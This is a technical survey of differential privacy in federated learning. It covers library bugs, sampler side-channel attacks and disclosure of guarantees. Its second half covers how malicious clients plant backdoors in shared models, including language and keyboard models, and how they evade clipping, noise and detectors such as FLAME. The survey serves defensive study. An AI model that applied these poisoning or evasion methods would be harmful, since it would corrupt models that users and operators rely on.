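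In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) audited 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations. Their tool runs a program on two datasets that differ in one record, using the same random numbers and forcing the noise functions to return the same outputs. Everything outside the noise functions should then be identical, and the inputs to those functions should differ by no more than the declared sensitivity. The test takes little computing power and shows which step is at fault, but it can miss bugs that the chosen datasets don't trigger.

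One library clipped a copy of the data and then computed its result from the original. Opacus, a widely used library for private training in PyTorch, set its expected batch size from the exact number of records, which is private under the add-or-remove adjacency rule. This leak matters mainly for small datasets. Cebere and colleagues recommend asking the user for a public size, or releasing a noisy one and counting that release against the privacy budget. They also recommend that libraries make users choose an adjacency rule, because code that is correct for replacement can be wrong for addition and removal.

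Many libraries also mishandled "not a number" (NaN), the value a computer returns for undefined results such as 0/0. A comparison with NaN is always false, so a check for updates longer than C doesn't catch an update that contains NaN. One such update makes the sum NaN, whatever noise the server adds, which reveals that some client sent one. Clients should replace these updates with zeros before clipping.

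Reusing a random seed can cancel the noise. If the server adds the same noise to the sums of two rounds, an attacker can subtract one result from the other to get the exact difference between the sums. This could happen if a server crashes, restores its random-number generator from a saved state and repeats a round with different clients. The server must draw fresh noise for each new sum, and it should use a cryptographically secure generator.

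Agrawal and colleagues planted three further faults in a program with a nominal ε of 8:

| Fault | True ε | Lower bound, best earlier method | Lower bound, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise scaled for half the actual clipping threshold | 22.0 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many steps as planned | 12.1 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Twice the sampling rate used in the accounting | 18.9 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

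An audit exposes a fault only if its lower bound on ε exceeds the claimed value of 8. The new method caught all three faults, while the earlier one missed the extra steps. The faults can be fixed by using one variable for both the clipping and the noise, stopping at the planned step or recalculating ε, and accounting for the sampling actually used. The one-shot federated audit is useful where phones connect on their own schedules, because its canaries take part in the same pattern as real clients.

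### When the noise gives itself away

Even a program with the right σ can leak information, because computers can't represent every real number. A Gaussian sampler can produce only some of the values that the computer can store. An attacker can subtract a candidate sum from the noisy result and rule out the candidate if the sampler could never return the difference.

Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021), in *Are We There Yet?*, turned this into a working attack on the samplers in NumPy, PyTorch and Go. One common sampler draws two random fractions with a fixed denominator R, computes a number r from them and turns them into two noise values, s₁ and s₂. These satisfy

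r = e^(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2),

and r × R² must be a whole number. The attacker computes s₁ and s₂ for each candidate and checks whether r × R² is whole, allowing for rounding. A model update suits this attack well, because it has thousands of coordinates, each with its own noise.

One attack exploits gaps between the numbers a computer can store. It was tested on a federated client that trained a digit classifier with Opacus. The server knew two possible batches of 64 images, which differed in one image, and had to tell which one the client had used. It was right up to 92.6% of the time when the differing image had a different label from all the others, although even the weakest privacy guarantee tested, ε = 0.68, should limit any attacker to about 66%. The attack didn't work when the image resembled the rest of the batch. More noise made the attack more successful, because large values leave more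 of these gaps.

Discarding the second noise value, which the attacker needs, partly fixes the problem. A more thorough fix is to use discrete Gaussian noise on a grid, as secure aggregation already requires. In Jin and colleagues' tests, this gave the same accuracy as ordinary Gaussian noise when the grid was fine enough.

Some discrete samplers take longer to produce large values, so someone who can time them can estimate how much noise they added. In an attack on a single sum with discrete Laplace noise, the attacker used timing to identify which of two datasets the program had used up to 99.65% of the time. The sampler should therefore take constant time or generate its noise in advance. Timing attacks are less of a threat to model updates, because an observer usually sees only the total time for thousands of draws.

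### What a stated guarantee should disclose

NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226, 2025) arrange the parts of a guarantee in a pyramid. The top contains ε and the unit of privacy, such as a record or a person. The middle contains the algorithm and its correctness, and the base contains the trust model, the security of the data and how the organisation collected it. Each level depends on those beneath it, so a small ε gives little protection if the noise code is faulty or someone can read the data before noise is added.

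For a federated model, a useful statement would give:

- ε and δ for the whole run, with the protected unit and the adjacency rule;
- the clipping threshold, the noise multiplier, the number of rounds and the limits on participation;
- how the system chose clients, and whether the accounting assumes that this choice stays secret;
- whether the guarantee covers every intermediate model or only the final one;
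- who can see updates before they carry the full noise;
- whether the budget includes tuning;
- which software added the noise and how anyone tested it.

These details can greatly change the published ε. For the DP-FedAvg language model, an operator could truthfully publish ε = 4.6, or about 50 if the attacker is assumed to know when an average user took part. Audit results also belong in the statement, but separate from the proved ε and with a description of what the attacker could see.

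## Do clipping and noise also stop poisoned updates?

Clipping and noise limit how much any client can change the model, including a malicious one. Clipping alone makes the crudest attacks less effective and reduces accuracy only slightly. Noise also helps, but the amounts researchers add for this purpose are usually far too small to give a meaningful ε. The formal protection also weakens quickly as the number of malicious clients grows.

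In a poisoning attack, someone who controls one or more clients uses them to damage the shared model. The attacker can change the training data, for instance by swapping labels, or the model update itself. Untargeted poisoning makes the whole model worse, which the operator can notice by testing it. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally except on inputs the attacker has chosen. A backdoored keyboard might suggest one restaurant after "my favorite restaurant is", and a backdoored intrusion detector might classify one kind of malware traffic as harmless.

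### How far malicious clients can push

An attacker can scale up a single unclipped update until it outweighs all the others. Once every update is clipped to length C, k malicious clients out of n equally weighted clients can add at most kC/n to the average. For example, 5 malicious clients out of 100 can add at most 0.05C.

A push of that size can still matter if it is repeated over many rounds, because malicious updates can all point the same way while honest ones partly cancel each other. If five in 100 participants are malicious in every round and no other updates oppose theirs, their total contribution reaches C after 20 rounds and 50C after 1,000. Honest clients' updates will oppose them if those clients' data include correctly labelled examples of the targeted inputs.

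The server's noise has standard deviation zC/n in every direction. In one round, k malicious clients can push the average by kC/n, which is k/z standard deviations. Over T rounds, their total push grows in proportion to T while the noise grows only with √T, so the ratio becomes k√T/z. At z = 1, five clients can push the average by 5 standard deviations in one round and by 50 after 100 rounds. Noise can mask a brief push by one client, but a persistent group outweighs the noise unless z also grows with √T, as a fixed privacy budget requires.

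Noise in the other directions may still disrupt a backdoor that depends on small, precise changes to many parameters, but it disrupts the model's ordinary abilities in the same way.

### What the experiments found

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) reports that a backdoor survived clipping and noise when the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants in a single round. Clipping and noise strict enough to stop the backdoor greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

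Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, were more optimistic. They trained a digit classifier on handwriting from 3,383 users, with 30 users per round and one attacker in every round. The attacker knew the clipping threshold and wanted the model to read certain users' 7s as 1s. A threshold of 3 largely stopped the attack. It caused almost no loss of accuracy because about 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2 in most rounds. A threshold of 5 did not stop the attack, but adding a little noise helped. The attack also became much less effective when fewer than 1% of all users were malicious.

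Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020) repeated this kind of test with noise meant for privacy in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*. They used 2,400 clients, 24 per round, again with one attacker in each round. In their local version of differential privacy, clients train with DP-SGD, so the guarantee covers single records.

| Defence | Backdoor success | Accuracy on ordinary digits |
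|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Clipping at 5 | 37% | about 90% |
| Clipping at 5 with weak noise | 16% | about 90% |
| Clipping at 3 | 7% | about 90% |
| Local noise, record-level ε = 7.5 | 47% | 82% |
| Local noise, record-level ε = 3 | 10% | 62–69% |
| Central noise, client-level ε = 8 | 38% | 83% |
| Central noise, client-level ε = 3 | 6% | 78% |

Naseri and colleagues conclude that both forms of differential privacy defend better than clipping alone or clipping with weak noise, which is true when the clipping threshold is 5. But clipping at 3 stopped the backdoor almost as well as central noise at ε = 3, and the model was about 12 percentage points more accurate. For an operator who cares only about this attack, a well-chosen threshold looks like the better choice.

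Other tasks were harder to defend. In a test on Reddit comments, the attacker tried to make the model complete sentences about London with chosen words. Central noise at ε = 1.2 lowered the success rate of three such backdoors from about 80% to between 39% and 50%, while word-prediction accuracy fell from about 20% to 16%.

With 10 malicious clients among 100, all taking part in every round, central noise at a stated ε of 3 cut backdoor success on digits from 67% to 20%, but also cut accuracy from 98% to 82%. That accuracy is hard to reconcile with the stated ε. Over 300 rounds of full participation, ε = 3 at δ = 10⁻⁵ requires z ≈ 24, or noise of 0.24C on every coordinate of the average. Even in a small network with 100,000 parameters, that noise would be 76 times as long as the longest possible average update. Training probably used less noise, and so gave less privacy, than the stated ε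 requires.

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, tried to get by with less noise. Their server first discards updates that point in unusual directions, then clips the rest to the median length and finally adds noise. They tested each step on an intrusion detector with 40 malicious clients among 100:

| σ of the noise | Noise only: backdoor success | Noise only: accuracy | All three steps: backdoor success | All three steps: accuracy |
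|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.08 | 3.5% | 66.7% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 0% | 54.2% | 0% | 87.6% |

Noise alone removed the backdoor only at levels that also ruined the detector. After filtering and clipping, at most an eighth of that much noise was enough. The combined method requires most clients to be honest, and it failed when more than half were malicious.

### Noise for robustness is not noise for privacy

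Sun and colleagues call their defence "weak" differential privacy and say privacy was not their goal. They give 0.025 as the variance of the noise in their text but label it σ in a figure. If 0.025 is the standard deviation of the noise added to the average of 30 updates clipped at 5, z is 0.15. A client that takes part in one round then has an ε of about 50. Lowering ε to 1 would take 25 times as much noise.

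Nguyen and colleagues set σ to between 0.001 and 0.01 times the clipping threshold and report nominal ε values from 395 to 4,191. Differential privacy only limits how much more likely a backdoor can become, and at ε = 395 that limit is a factor of e³⁹⁵. It therefore does not support their theorem that a differentially private model with such noise is free of backdoors. Their experiments are much better evidence for the method.

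Recent tests use similarly little noise. *DOPA* (2025) sets the clipping threshold to 1 and σ to 0.0015. If that noise is added to the average, a round would need about 2,500 participants to reach ε = 1. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), which studies federated training of language models, the attacker is the server, so clients clip their updates at 5 and add their own noise. The largest noise multiplier that kept training stable was 0.0001, and the backdoor survived it. With noise that weak, 1.4 billion clients would have to contribute for the sum to reach ε = 1 in a single round.

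### What a privacy guarantee proves about poisoning

A client-level guarantee does imply some robustness, whatever the attack. As with groups of records, the factors multiply: each honest client that a malicious one replaces can raise the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. Leaving out δ,

Pr[outcome with k malicious clients] ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[outcome with none].

Here ε has to hold under the replacement rule.

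Suppose honest training would produce a harmful behaviour by accident once in 1,000 runs. The table shows how likely k malicious clients could make that behaviour if the whole run has ε = 1. The last column assumes full participation and δ = 10⁻⁵, and uses the fact that k clients can move each noisy sum at most k times as far as one client can.

| Malicious clients | Limit from e^(kε) | Limit from the exact Gaussian calculation |
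|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.24% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 15% | 4.0% |
| 10 | none | 34% |
| 20 | none | 99% |

For a given ε, these limits don't depend on the number of honest clients, so the limit for ten malicious phones is the same among a thousand phones as among a million. At the DP-FedAvg language model's ε of 4.6, one malicious client could raise the probability from 0.1% to 10%, and the simple formula gives no limit for two malicious clients.

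Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, turn this into a certificate for single predictions. Let F_A be the model's confidence in its top class, averaged over many private training runs, and F_B its confidence in the runner-up. With δ = 0, k malicious clients can at worst divide F_A by e^(kε) and multiply F_B by the same factor. The top class stays on top as long as F_A/F_B exceeds e^(2kε). Including δ, the prediction is safe for every k below

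K = (1/(2ε)) × ln[(F_A(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (F_B(e^ε − 1) + δ)].

The experiment used a model that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, with 200 clients, 20 per round. At the best privacy budget, ε ≈ 0.63 with δ = 0.0029, some predictions were certified against about four malicious clients, and the model kept 97% accuracy. For this budget, the formula gives K = 3.4 at 99% average confidence and at most 4.5, at complete confidence. At ε = 4.6, certifying a prediction against even one malicious client would require nearly 10,000 times as much confidence in the top class as in the runner-up.

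A smaller ε doesn't always let the method certify against more attackers, because the extra noise makes the model less confident. On the harder task of telling aeroplanes from birds, the best ε was about 0.15. Uneven data across clients also lowered the number of attackers the method could certify against.

The figure of four may also be too high. The noise is scaled to C, but the attack replaces clients' data, which can change the sum by 2C, so the certified number may be nearer two. The certificate also applies to the average prediction of many models. Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models to estimate that average, and they acknowledge that using them all multiplies the privacy loss.

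Better accounting helps somewhat. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives certificates from the full curve of (ε, δ) pairs instead of a single pair, and these can also cover an attacker who alters both the training data and the test image. However, the experiments use centralised training and measure robustness by the number of poisoned records, not malicious clients. The method also still requires training many models.

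### When the attacker controls the clipping

All these limits assume that a trusted party clips the updates. In DP-FedAvg the user's own device does the clipping, and an attacker who controls the device can skip it. An oversized upload doesn't weaken the honest clients' privacy, since their own updates still have norm at most C, but it removes the limit of kC/n.

An attacker can also benefit from skipping the noise. In Naseri and colleagues' tests, the backdoor worked better when only the honest clients added local noise than when there was no defence. The noise also made the model less accurate. When 30 of the 100 clients were malicious, accuracy on digits fell from about 96% to 76%.

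A server that receives each update separately can clip it again. With secure aggregation, the server receives only the sum, so it can't clip individual updates. Clipping the sum would limit the size of the step but would not stop one huge update from determining its direction.

Sun and colleagues suggest range proofs, which let a client prove cryptographically that its hidden update respects the bound. Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *PRoVEFL*, list several systems that enforce such bounds through proofs or other checks, including RoFL, EIFFeL, ACORN and ELSA. Their own system spreads encrypted updates over several servers and keeps them private if at least one server is honest. It supports length limits and rules that compare updates with one another, and they report that it runs up to ten times faster than ELSA.

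Checking hidden updates can be slow. A version of FLAME that runs between two servers, neither of which sees the updates, took about six hours of server time per round for a model with 20 million parameters and 100 clients. *FLVoogd* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2022) avoids some of this work by having each client split its update into a length and a direction vector, so the servers only need to cap the length. But the bound holds only if the direction vector has length 1, and the published server algorithm doesn't check this.

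Another way to avoid the problem is to train inside protected server hardware, as Gboard now does. The server's program does the clipping, so a malicious phone can falsify its data but cannot push the norm of the resulting update above C.

A malicious update of length C passes any check that requires only a proof of length, because the proof doesn't show what the update does. It may therefore be useful for the server to look for suspicious updates as well.

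### When privacy noise hides the attack

Noise added by clients makes malicious updates harder to detect. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six defences that look for such updates, including FLAME, in training with record-level noise. Malicious clients that left out the noise produced a strong backdoor, but their updates stood out. Adding the noise as required weakened the backdoor, but the defences then had trouble telling the malicious updates from honest ones.

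Li and colleagues then show that coordinated attackers can avoid this trade-off. With a moderate privacy budget, their attack succeeded 90.3% of the time on average against the six defences across four image and text datasets. Every countermeasure they tried reduced accuracy or privacy, and none worked in every setting.

This is strong evidence against relying on client-side noise together with anomaly detection. It applies less to central noise, because a trusted server can inspect the updates before adding noise. But the privacy analysis must then account for the filtering. If one client's update can cause the server to discard ten others, that client can change the sum by up to 11C, and noise scaled to C is too small to hide the change.
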